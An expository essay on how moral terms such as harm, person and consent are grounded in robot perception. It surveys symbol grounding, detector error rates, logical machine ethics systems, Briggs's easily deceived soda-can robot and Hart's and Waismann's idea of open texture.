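# Grounding moral terms such as harm, person, consent and combatant in robot perception and world models

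## Rules, predicates and what a robot perceives

Machine ethics studies how to build artificial systems whose behaviour meets moral standards. Many of its proposals are rules that use ordinary moral and legal words: a robot must not harm a person, must not touch a patient without consent, must not fire on anyone who is not a combatant. The robot must apply these words using only the output of its cameras, microphones and force sensors, the labels that software attaches to that output, and an internal model of its surroundings. Grounding is the process of connecting the words in a rule to this data or to the model, and it can fail however good the rule is.

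The best-known rule of this kind is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which begins by forbidding a robot to injure a human being. In *Deciding Machines*, Greenberg (2020) analyzed that clause and found questions that a robot must answer through perception and reasoning before it can start any moral deliberation: what a human being is, how a human gets injured, and what is injurious to one.

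### Top-down machine ethics

In top-down machine ethics, programmers explicitly write moral rules or a moral theory into a system, such as a list of prohibitions, Kant's categorical imperative or the utilitarian instruction to maximise welfare, and a reasoning component applies them to each case. Bottom-up methods instead train a model on large collections of human moral judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, which was built on 1.7 million such judgements, and also describes hybrids of the two approaches. According to the paper, top-down methods often struggle in complex situations that depend heavily on context.

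The planner in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) shows what a top-down system can look like inside. The robot's world is a finite set of Boolean variables, statements that are either true or false, and a utility function $u$ attaches a number to every action and every fact. On a consequentialist principle, the moral value of a plan is the sum over all the facts that hold in its final state $s$:

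$$u(s) = \sum_{v \text{ true in } s} u(v)$$

Suppose "the resident has her supper" counts +2, "the resident has a bruise" counts −10 and every other fact counts 0. A plan that ends with both scores −8, which is worse than doing nothing, which scores 0. But the robot will reject such a plan only if "the resident has a bruise" comes out true in its model when the plan really would bruise her.

### One rule in a care robot

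Take an imaginary care robot that carries meals and laundry around a nursing home at night (all the figures for it here are invented). It has one moral rule, "do not harm a person", which a programmer might write as

$$\forall a\,\forall x\;\big(\mathrm{Person}(x) \land \mathrm{Harms}(a,x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Forbidden}(a)\big)$$

Under this rule, any action $a$ is forbidden if it harms a thing $x$ and $x$ is a person. Person and Harms are predicates, which are terms in a rule that are true or false of something. Person(x) is true or false of a single thing, and Harms(a, x) is true or false of an action and the thing it affects.

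The robot is at the door of a room with a supper tray. An elderly resident sits in an armchair, her walking frame in front of her, and the shortest route to the table would push the frame aside. The camera delivers a grid of colour values many times a second. A force sensor in the robot's wrist delivers a number in newtons, close to zero until the arm touches something. A detector, here a neural network trained on pictures that people have labelled, turns the camera image into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1: person 0.94, armchair 0.90, walking frame 0.72. (The score is not automatically a probability. How often a detection with a score of 0.94 is right is something the builders have to measure.)

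The labelling function then maps a state or sensor reading to the set of predicates held true there. In this robot it does little more than apply a threshold. Any label with a score above 0.5 counts as true, so the reading becomes the set {Person(o1), Armchair(o2), WalkingFrame(o3)}. This discards information, because later steps treat scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same and don't receive a label that scored 0.49. More careful designs pass probabilities along. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common two-part arrangement in which a "concept extractor" maps an image to concepts and an "inference layer" derives the decision from those concepts and prior knowledge. Its running example is a car with concepts for pedestrians and red lights and a rule to stop for either.

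The labels go into the world model, the agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot that simulates each of its possible next actions, evaluates the consequences, and picks one using harm-minimisation rules that its builders coded. In the resident's room, the simulation predicts that the straight route will push the walking frame out of her reach and that a detour will touch nothing.

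The last component is the ethical reasoner, which applies moral rules to the predicates it is given and permits, forbids or ranks actions. It needs a truth value for Harms(straight route, resident). The camera cannot supply one, because the action has not happened yet and a displaced walking frame does not look like an injury. The force sensor's readings would be misleading. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, compare a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe, which they count as an inconvenience and not a harm, with a floor-cleaning robot in a shop that knocks away an elderly person's cane or walker, which may cause serious injury. Ranking the two cases by the force on the person's body would make the toe bump the more serious one, since the second robot need not touch the person.

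Their answer is a "harm ontology", a catalogue of the kinds of harm people are open to, which one of the team is building as a graph of linked facts. Computer vision identifies the objects in a scene and their attributes. The graph links those attributes to hazards, and the hazards to the vulnerabilities of the particular people present. Danger is therefore a relation between an object's attribute and a person's vulnerability. If the graph connects "walking frame out of reach" to "fall" for a resident who cannot stand unaided, Harms is true and the robot takes the detour. If that link is missing, the robot drives straight ahead even though its reasoner works correctly. The article is theoretical and does not test the graph, so it is unknown how many such links a real nursing home would need.

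Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, isolates the same weakness by imagining a robot with a single ethical rule: do not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to your operator. With one rule, a perfect reasoner is easy to build, so any wrongdoing must come from the information it is given. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But when told to move in front of the tower and then go straight, it knocks the tower down, because nothing in its knowledge connects going straight with a falling tower. A programmer can add that connection, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it, and the list of connections grows with every new thing the robot can do.

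### Counting the detector's errors

A false negative occurs when a detector misses something that is present, and a false positive occurs when it reports something that is absent. Suppose the care robot checks rooms 1,000 times in a night, and a person is in view in 200 of those checks. The detector reports a person 190 times. It is right 180 times, and the other 10 reports are triggered by a dressing gown on a hook. The detector has therefore produced 10 false positives and 20 false negatives.

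Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector reports:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{180}{180+10} \approx 95\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{180}{180+20} = 90\%$$

Overall accuracy is 97%, which is higher than either only because it includes the 790 rooms the robot correctly classified as empty. When a person is in view, the robot still misses them one time in ten.

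For the rule about harm, a false negative is much more serious than a false positive, because it removes a person from the rule's protection altogether, whereas a false positive only makes the robot wait for an object such as a dressing gown. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would normally raise recall but reduce precision, and a robot that stops for every coat will deliver few meals. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many needless stops to accept to avoid missing one person, which is a moral question even if the threshold looks like a technical setting.

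### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the interpretation of a formal symbol system could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A classical program manipulates symbols by their shape alone. Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese words. A rule base has the same problem, because defining Person in terms of Human, and Human in terms of Living and Body, only links symbols to other symbols.

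Harnad thought that proposing to connect a camera to the symbol system trivialised the problem, because the hard part is picking out, from the sensory input, the objects and events that the symbols refer to. He proposed grounding symbols from the bottom up, starting with two kinds of representation. "Iconic" representations are analog copies of the sensory input, which are enough to tell two things apart. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything they might be confused with, and a neural network could learn these features. The names of the categories are the elementary symbols, and combinations of names inherit their grounding. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight.

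A modern detector does something close to Harnad's middle step, but researchers dispute whether this solves the symbol grounding problem. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions and judged none of them valid, because each presupposes some of the meaning it was supposed to explain. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) reports that the roboticist Luc Steels considered the problem solved to some extent. Language models have reopened the argument. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five senses of grounding, takes reference to things in the world as the central one, and argues that some language models achieve it without a camera or a body. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models only circumvent the problem, because they work on text by people who had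 already done the grounding.

Robot builders can ignore much of this dispute. Harnad conceded in a footnote that, strictly speaking, models of the mind need intrinsic meaning but AI in general does not, though he suspected that robotics and machine vision would benefit from grounding. The care robot needs Person(x) to be true when a person is in the chair and false otherwise, and anyone in the room can check whether it is correct.

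### What moral terms add

Walking into the room works for "person", at least in a nursing home. It works much less well for "harm" or "consent".

Part of the reason is that moral terms depend on norms. A surgeon's incision and a stab wound can be the same cut. Hutler and colleagues want a surgical robot to treat a correct incision as no harm and a nicked artery as a harm, and the difference lies in what the operation permits. Whether doing nothing counts as causing harm also depends on norms. On their account, a surgical robot that leaves a sponge in the wound has caused the infection that follows, because it had taken on the task. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs has no such responsibility to prevent harm on the floor above. Even in Briggs's story about soda-can towers, ownership depends on norms. A camera can show that a tower is red, but when the operator claims that the former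 owner gave him the red tower just before the experiment, inspecting the cans will not show whether that is true.

Other terms depend on what people think and want. Whether a resident has consented to help with washing depends partly on what she understood and whether she was willing, and a robot cannot see either of these the way it can see an armchair. According to Briggs, telling combatants from non-combatants in peacekeeping also requires some analysis of intentions. People have to infer these things from speech and behaviour too, so the difficulty is not unique to robots. But the inference is a further step after detection and adds its own errors, and the people being observed may be lying.

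Whether an action counts as harm can also depend on what would otherwise have happened. If the care robot catches a resident by the arm as she falls, it may leave a bruise. The force sensor registers the grip and the camera can detect the bruise, but no sensor records the broken hip she avoided. Only the world model can supply that, by predicting what would have happened if the robot had not caught her.

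In principle, a programmer can define Harm as a combination of simpler terms, just as Harnad defines "zebra" by combining "horse" and "stripes". Such a definition grounds the new term only if each simpler term is already grounded, as "horse" and "stripes" are. A definition of harm would need the terms "permitted", "willing" and "worse than otherwise", which are not features of a sensory projection.

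### Three failures

When the care robot breaks its rule, or when nobody can say whether it did, the cause may be a term in the rule whose meaning is unsettled, a detection error, or something the robot doesn't represent. Each cause needs a different repair.

A term that is clear in familiar cases may have no settled application in an unforeseen one, a possibility called open texture. Suppose a robot in a care home drops a metal tray at three in the morning. A resident wakes with a start, her heart pounding, and is asleep again ten minutes later. The robot's microphone measured the noise correctly and its camera recorded her flinch, but it is still unclear whether the robot harmed her. Hutler and colleagues include emotional harms in their catalogue of harms but leave out momentary inconveniences, and a short fright resembles both. A better microphone would not settle the question, so someone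 with the standing to decide it, such as the home's management, a regulator or a court, must do so.

A detection error can make a robot miss a clear application of a rule. For example, a resident has fallen asleep on a sofa with a blanket over her head. The detector gives "person" a score of 0.31, which is below the threshold, so the robot records only a sofa with bedding and sets a heavy laundry basket down on her. Nobody disputes that she is a person or that the basket hurt her. More training pictures of covered people, a thermal camera or a lower threshold might help, and the builders can measure how much.

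A robot's model may have no representation of a person at all. Many mobile robots navigate with an occupancy map, a grid that records whether each small cell of floor has something in it. If the care robot has only this map, a sleeping resident and a heap of laundry are both patches of occupied cells, however accurate the map is. The detector's recall is irrelevant because there is no "person" label for it to get right or wrong. The builders can still give the robot the rule "do not enter occupied cells", which will prevent most collisions with residents. But the rule will not stop the robot from parking across a doorway and trapping someone inside. If they relax it so that the robot may push light obstacles aside, it will give a resident's outstretched foot no more protection than a slipper. To fix this, the builders have to change what the model represents. Even then, the new variable may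 be named Person but track something else, such as wheelchairs, while the robot still behaves correctly in training. Marconato and colleagues discuss this kind of fault as a reasoning shortcut.

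## What logical machine ethics takes as given

Logical machine ethics is the branch of top-down machine ethics in which researchers write moral rules in a formal logic, so that a program can derive what a robot may do and people can check the derivation. The program must start from facts, such as that a certain act would harm a certain patient. In the care robot of the previous section, a detector and a world model produce these facts, but in most of the field's published examples, a person or another program supplies them ready-made.

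### Hospital robots with stipulated outcomes

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. A deontic logic formalises an ethical code, with operators for notions such as obligation. They wanted proofs so that people could trust the robots. Software that passes every test can still fail on the next case, and a proof that it will behave as expected rules this out.

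Their example is an intensive care unit with two robots. R1 looks after H1, who is on life support but recovering. R2 looks after H2, who needs a very costly drug for extreme pain. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists (*term*). R2 could hold back the painkiller to save the hospital money (*delay*). They grade the outcome (+!!), the best, if neither act occurs, (−) if only *delay* occurs, (−!) if only *term* occurs, and (−!!) if both occur.

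The researchers consider four ethical codes for governing the robots. J obliges R1 to perform *term*, and J* adds that R2 ought to *delay*. O obliges R2 not to *delay*, and O* adds that R1 ought not to perform *term*. The researchers then check whether the best outcome, (+!!), can be proved from each code, assuming that the robots meet their obligations. J and J* fail because they order at least one bad act, and O fails because it doesn't regulate R1. Only O* implies both that R1 does not perform *term* and that R2 does not *delay*, which together imply (+!!).

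None of this involves a measurement. Harm is represented by the name of an act and a sign attached to an outcome, and the researchers supplied both. Suppose H2's drip has come loose and the drug is running into the sheets. If R2 cannot detect this, it will record that it delivered the drug on time, and the theorem will still give (+!!).

The general method does leave a place for facts about the ward. Besides the code, a robot receives an "ethics-free ontology" with predicates such as Medication and Patient, and formulas describing its particular surroundings, such as the floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues expect no more than four million formulas in all, which they think automated provers can handle quickly enough. They mention perception only in a remark that others have begun to use logic for it in real time. A footnote gives the sort of formula that Asimov's First Law would require,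 and with $\mathrm{Ought}_x$ for "x ought to see to it that", it comes to this:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall p\;\big((\mathrm{Robot}(x) \land \mathrm{Human}(y)) \rightarrow (\mathrm{Injurious}(p,y) \rightarrow \mathrm{Ought}_x\,\neg p)\big)$$

A footnote in the paper gives the rule that if some state of affairs $p$ would injure a human, a robot ought to see to it that $p$ does not come about. The rule illustrates how expressive the logic must be, and the footnote leaves the term Injurious undefined. The paper does not include false inputs among the three problems it lists at the end as threats to the method, which are people who fail to meet their obligations, slow proofs, and domains for which nobody can write an ethical code.

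### Duties scored as whole numbers

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) learn rules from cases on which ethicists agree. They represent an action as a list of integers, one for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Their driving example has five duties: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to persons.

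In one case, the question is whether the car should take over from a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The researchers score taking control as (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone as (0, 0, 1, −1, 1). Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), so leaving the driver alone does better by two on autonomy and harm, and worse by two on speed. Leaving the driver alone is the agreed answer, so their program GenEth treats these differences as a positive example. From six such cases and their reversals, GenEth derived a principle, which is a list of minimum differences that make one action preferable to another.

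GenEth works out how to weigh harm against autonomy only after a person has decided that harm is at stake, and how much. In the driving example, the car's only evidence of an emergency is that the GPS destination is a hospital, which would also be true if the driver were a nurse late for her shift.

The Andersons put a principle of this kind into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. An overseer told it when the medicine was due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm would take to develop, with similar entries for the benefit. The robot then adjusted its duty scores as time passed. For example, if "considerable" counted as 2 and the harm took four hours to develop, a steady increase would add 0.5 an hour (the scale is invented here). Because the robot calculates harm from the overseer's estimates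 and the time elapsed, the score keeps rising if a nurse has already given the patient the pill and nobody tells the robot.

The same paper imagines a more capable robot, EthEl, working in an assisted living facility. When a resident in distress asks it to fetch a nurse, EthEl assigns the request a set of duty scores. The scenario doesn't explain how EthEl derives those scores from her voice and face. In another case, a resident keeps putting off his medicine, and the decisive fact comes from a doctor, who has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain.

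To evaluate the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson gave 28 dilemmas to five ethicists, who agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without him the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%. In addition, 60% of the questions came from the training cases. This is some evidence that the principles rank described cases as ethicists would, but the evaluation did not test whether a car or a care robot could tell which case it was in.

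### Proofs about what an agent believes

Formal verification is a stricter check on a program than testing. A common tool for it is the model checker, which explores every run the program could have and looks for one that violates a stated property. Applying this to a whole robot would require a model of the physical world, which is continuous and unpredictable. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore verify only the component that makes the decisions. This is a BDI agent, a program organised around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. With $\Box$ for "at all future moments" and $\mathbf{B}$ for "the agent believes", the safety property changes from the formula on the left to the one on the right:

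$$\Box\,\neg\mathrm{bad} \qquad\qquad \Box\,\mathbf{B}_{agent}\,\neg\mathrm{bad}$$

The left-hand formula means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the right-hand one as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Strictly, it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, which is more demanding. A robot whose map contains no people has no beliefs about people at all, so it would satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects on the world.

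One of their sample properties, for a robot searching the rubble after an earthquake, uses $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $\mathbf{I}$ for "the agent intends":

$$\mathbf{B}\,\text{found\_human} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,(\mathbf{B}\,\text{is\_free} \lor \mathbf{I}\,\text{make\_free})$$

One property to be verified is that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes that the human is free or intends to free them. A robot that drives past a buried survivor without detecting her satisfies this property, because it never forms the first belief. The belief found_human stands for "person". In this architecture, an "abstraction engine" turns continuous sensor data into discrete statements, for example exact coordinates into "within reasonable bounds of the desired position". During verification, the model checker replaces the abstraction engine, giving the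 agent every possible combination of incoming perceptions and checking what it decides on each.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe studies with explicitly moral inputs. In one, a robot can intercept a person heading for danger, and Asimov's laws serve as a test code. The researchers isolated the component that compares possible tasks and supplied it with annotations that marked, for each pair of tasks, one as better under a given law or the two as equal. The checker confirmed that the robot chooses a task that violates the law of self-preservation only if every alternative violates a higher law. In another study, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and each landing plan comes with a list of the principles it violates. A field containing people violates "do not harm people", an empty public road violates "do not damage property",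 and an empty field violates nothing. The checker showed that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available, but something else has to establish that a field is empty.

Recent work still states properties in terms of what an agent believes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example that an agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". It suggests translating such properties into ordinary language so that stakeholders can compare them with the system's requirements. If a translation dropped the word "believe", it would tell stakeholders that the agent will actually reach the location, which nobody had proved. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) also verifies models of decision-making, in this case ethical decision-making, using Petri nets, a mathematical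 notation for processes that move between states.

### The argument against these systems

The complaint about all this work can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A moral rule affects what a robot does only through the truth values that its reasoner receives.
2. On a working robot, perception and inference produce those truth values.
3. For moral terms, perception and inference are unreliable, or nobody has defined what they should deliver.
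4. The systems and their proofs assume that the truth values are correct.

Therefore, correct reasoning does not secure correct conduct.

Premise 1 roughly describes how a rule-based program works, but it is too narrow. A reasoner also depends on causal links and utilities that people must supply, as Dennis and Fisher discovered with a smart home that would not evacuate its residents. The house was dark and on fire, and the residents needed light to leave. The programmers had given "lights on" a utility of −1, for the resources it uses, and "people are safe" a utility of +10, so turning on the lights and evacuating had a total utility of +9. But the reasoner applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic moral thought that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Because "lights on" counted as a bad consequence and was the means of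 escape, the reasoner ruled out evacuation, even though all its facts about the fire were true. The designers could not at first agree on a repair, and now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute once a robot leaves the laboratory, although what counts as inference varies. The robot may run a detector, simulate what will happen next, or decide whether to believe what somebody has just told it.

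Premise 3 holds better for some terms than for others. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, observes that a rule of the form "if X, do Y" presupposes some grasp of what X means. Formal semantics avoids this problem by declaring terms true or false in a model, without establishing how the model corresponds to reality. Moral language adds "thick" concepts such as *generous* and *selfish*, which both describe and evaluate an act. Some philosophers think the two parts can be separated, in which case an engineer could use a detector for the description and a rule for the evaluation. Others, including Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams, treat them as inseparable. If they are right, it is hard to see what list of observable features would pick out selfish acts and no others.

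Much of the support for premise 4 comes from researchers in the field. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reviewed the main implemented systems and found that their case studies either gather evidence in very simple ways or use "some oracle" to provide it in a suitable form. They quote the designers of Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons, who call accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, explicitly sets aside the perceptual capabilities a robot would need to recognise a morally charged situation, because his subject is decision-making.

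The conclusion follows without premise 4. If rules work only through their inputs, and the process that produces those inputs is unreliable, then a robot with a perfect reasoner can still do wrong. Premise 4 supports the further charge that the field has taken the difficult part as given.

### Briggs's robot and its lying operator

Briggs argued in 2012 that even a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner would have to translate low-level perceptions into the morally relevant details that the reasoner takes as input, and that a mistake in the translation could produce unethical behaviour. The systems he had surveyed took such details as given, including whether a soldier was surrendering.

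A false statement from the operator is enough to make Briggs's soda-can robot break its only rule, which is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The operator wants to knock down the red tower while its owner is away. The robot has been programmed to know that driving forward can topple a tower, so it refuses an order to drive forward as well as a direct order to knock the tower down. Briggs calls this version GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", because it believes everything the operator tells it. When the operator says that its sensor is malfunctioning and that the tower in front of it is really green, GI-1 drives into the red tower.

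GI-2 can check its own sensors and gives their readings priority over what people tell it. It answers that the sensors are working and that the operator must be mistaken. The operator then says that the former owner gave him the red tower just before the experiment, and GI-2 drives into the tower.

The next version, GI/PS-1 (the added letters stand for "paranoid skeptic"), stops accepting any of the operator's claims once he has given an unethical order, so he cannot trick it. But members of the public who try the robot complain that it becomes unusable. One had simply forgotten which tower was which, and the robot would not accept his explanation.

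The reasoner works correctly in all three versions. The robot can detect the lie about colour by checking its camera, but it cannot check the lie about the gift, because testimony is its only evidence. Briggs suggests that the robot should find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that his order will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. It could ask him, but then it would be judging his honesty by his own answers. It also cannot work through every trick he might try, because there are so many possibilities that it would become too slow to be useful.

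The first threat Bringsjord and colleagues identified, in a passage Briggs quotes, was that people working with robots will sometimes fail in their obligations. They treated this as a logical problem about what a robot should infer once somebody has broken a duty. Briggs adds that the person who breaks the duty may also be the robot's source of facts.

Briggs's one coherent case is enough to show that a perfect reasoner can fail. Because he ran no trial, his work doesn't show how often real operators would lie or how many lies a better robot would catch. He thought that nothing in principle prevents a solution, though it might be far off.

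### Replies

**Conditional guarantees are still worth having.** This reply succeeds against premise 4 as worded. The proofs of Dennis and colleagues cover every combination of inputs, including false ones, so they do not assume that the agent's beliefs are true. That assumption enters when someone reads the result as a promise about the world. The premise should therefore be that the proofs either assume correct inputs or leave open whether the inputs are correct. Such proofs are useful in practice because they can rule out a care robot that detects a person on the sofa and puts the laundry basket down on her anyway. Improving the detector would not rule this out. Dennis and colleagues also argue that a proof about the whole world would depend on assumptions deep in a model, where users might never find them.

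The conclusion still holds, and their own caveat about external effects nearly states it. The reply helps Bringsjord and colleagues less, because they preferred proof to testing, which they thought unreliable. Only testing can establish how often a detector is right, so a robot that reasons by proof from a detector's output is no more trustworthy than the tests on that detector.

**People and learned systems have the same problem.** One can accept every premise of the argument and still object that they don't count against logic in particular. The comparison is fair. A human assistant who heard that the owner had given the tower away might well knock it down too, and few people would blame him. A network trained to steer directly from camera images has no predicate Person that could be false, but it can still fail to respond to a pedestrian. The argument alone therefore gives no reason to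 prefer a learned robot to a rule-based one.

It is weaker as a defence, because people can recover from a false input in ways these robots cannot. Scheutz imagines a cat jumping onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner. The machine starts up, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The robot does not detect the harm, so it cannot learn to avoid it, whereas an owner would see the cat limping. He adds that a human carer who is unsure what to do can draw on empathy, and can later justify to a supervisor why they broke a rule.

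**In a narrow domain, engineers can define the predicates.** This is an objection to premise 3. Stenseke concedes it for extremely limited cases, such as a toaster that could use sensors to tell whether bread is under-baked, baked or burnt. "This toast is bad" would then express a fact about its states. The Andersons would restrict machines to decisions on which ethicists already agree, and their medicine reminder has a workable measure of harm because a medical overseer can estimate the effect of a missed dose.

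*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a kitchen robot that shows both what this approach can do and where it stops. When somebody asks the robot for something to cut a tomato with, its vision system assigns hasSharpEdge(knife) a strength of 0.95. The robot's certainty that it is in a kitchen is 1.0, and the rule that sharp-edged things in kitchens are for cutting has a strength of 0.8. Multiplying the three gives 0.76 for cutWith(self, knife). Every step is engineered and can be explained.

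Next the robot has to decide whether it may carry the knife up behind the person. It has no detector for "threatening", so it compares its plan with three stored stories with moral verdicts. A surprise attack with a baseball bat scores 0.4465 for similarity, a surprise bunch of flowers 0.4285, and a cook who warns people while carrying a hot saucepan 0.2910. The closest match is a moral violation, so the robot changes its plan to call out first. The saucepan story then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead. If the flowers story had scored 0.02 higher in the first comparison, the robot would have approached with the knife without warning. Sarathy and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and caution that the scores follow no particular scale.

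So the reply defeats premise 3 for terms that an engineer can tie to something observable in a fixed setting, such as a sharp edge or a missed dose, but not for "threatening", even in one kitchen with three stories to choose from.

**A separate reasoner makes faults easier to find.** *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a robot's high-level decisions to a symbolic component, so that engineers can verify its choices. Dennis and Fisher (2018) proposed dividing the work further, with an "ethical arbiter" that draws on several "evidential reasoners", each responsible for one ethical feature such as safety or privacy. Engineers could then verify the arbiter and measure the accuracy of each evidential reasoner separately. This is consistent with all the premises and makes premise 2 easier to accept. If the care robot hurts the woman under the blanket and its log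 records Person as false, the engineers know to fix the detector rather than the rule.

The benefit depends on somebody noticing the injury and checking the log against what really happened, and on each evidential reasoner having a clearly defined task. For safety, the task is fairly clear, since the reasoner can simulate the action and check who gets hit. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation doesn't help establish risks to a person's free will and autonomy, and that what makes a suitable ethical feature is poorly understood. An engineer can add a box labelled "autonomy" to the diagram, but nobody can measure how often its output is wrong until somebody decides what that output should be.

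## Open-textured terms and their measurable substitutes

An engineer who wants to measure how often a "harm" detector is wrong needs a list of right answers. Nobody can complete that list because "harm" is open-textured, so engineers usually replace the word with something a sensor can measure. This gives the software a definite input but also changes the rule.

### Waismann's cat and Hart's park

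Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher from the Vienna Circle, introduced the idea of open texture in 1945 while arguing against verificationism, the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) draws a definition from his paper, on which a predicate $P$ has open texture if there could be an object $a$ for which neither the established use of $P$ nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether $P$ holds of $a$.

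Waismann's example is a cat in the next room. Someone goes in, sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and looking more closely would not settle which, because nobody had decided what to call such a thing. Waismann granted that cats do not do this, but his argument required only that they might.

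The word "mother", an example Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, has actually gone through this change. Its meaning was clear as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the foetus and, adoption aside, raised the child. Reproductive technology can now divide these roles among three women, and it is pointless to ask which of them is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts observe that a word's open texture can become apparent when an assumption behind its normal use fails.

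The care robot's rule against harming a person also rests on the assumption that a person's body ends at her skin. Suppose a resident has a prosthetic hand that sends touch signals to the nerves in her arm, and the robot shuts a drawer on it. The fingers crack and she cries out. Whoever wrote the rule counted a bruise as injury and a bent walking frame as property damage, and had no reason to decide how to classify damage that has features of both.

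The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart adopted Waismann's phrase "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example, first published in 1958, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car falls in what he called the core of the rule. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in its penumbra, where there are reasons both for and against applying it. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart was answering the legal realists, many of whom he thought had exaggerated law's uncertainty because they studied the difficult cases that reach appeal courts.

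Hart credited Waismann in a note, but scholars disagree about whether the two meant the same thing. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Waismann was describing concepts that are not vague now but could become so if something extraordinary happened, while Hart was describing a "fringe of vagueness" that every general rule already has. Thornton blames part of the confusion on the English translation, since Waismann's German term meant "porosity of concepts" and "open texture" leaves out the word "concepts". Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, also distinguishes the two, and reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves judges some discretion. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects the claim that law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of the language it is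 written in.

The difference matters in practice to someone programming a robot. Roller skates existed when Hart wrote, so anyone drafting a park rule could have listed them and decided whether the rule covered them. Likewise, a nursing home's managers can decide before the robot arrives whether a short fright from a dropped tray counts as harm. They cannot decide cases like the giant cat in advance, because nobody knows which cases to list.

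Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that even a term's core meaning could settle whether a rule applied. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park covered it without considering the rule's purpose. A care robot could face the same difficulty. If its rule is "do not strike a resident" and a resident is choking, sharp blows between her shoulder blades are plainly strikes but may save her life, so defining "strike" would not settle what the robot ought to do.

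### Vagueness, ambiguity and moral disagreement

A care home might instruct its robot not to come close to a sleeping resident. "Close" is vague because, although ten centimetres is close and two metres is not, people hesitate over some distances in between. The managers can settle those cases by choosing a threshold, say 50 centimetres, much as Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man "tall" from 1.835 metres upwards. Waismann thought this distinguished vagueness from open texture: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts leave it undecided whether one is a kind of the other. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* rejects Waismann's description of open texture as the possibility of vagueness and prefers Wittgenstein's handling of the same ideas.

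Ambiguity is easier to resolve. If the robot is told to collect the glasses from the bedside tables at night, it may take the tumblers or the spectacles. Both senses are clear, and the person who gave the order can say at once which she meant. The mistake could still be serious, because a resident who gets up in the dark without her spectacles may fall.

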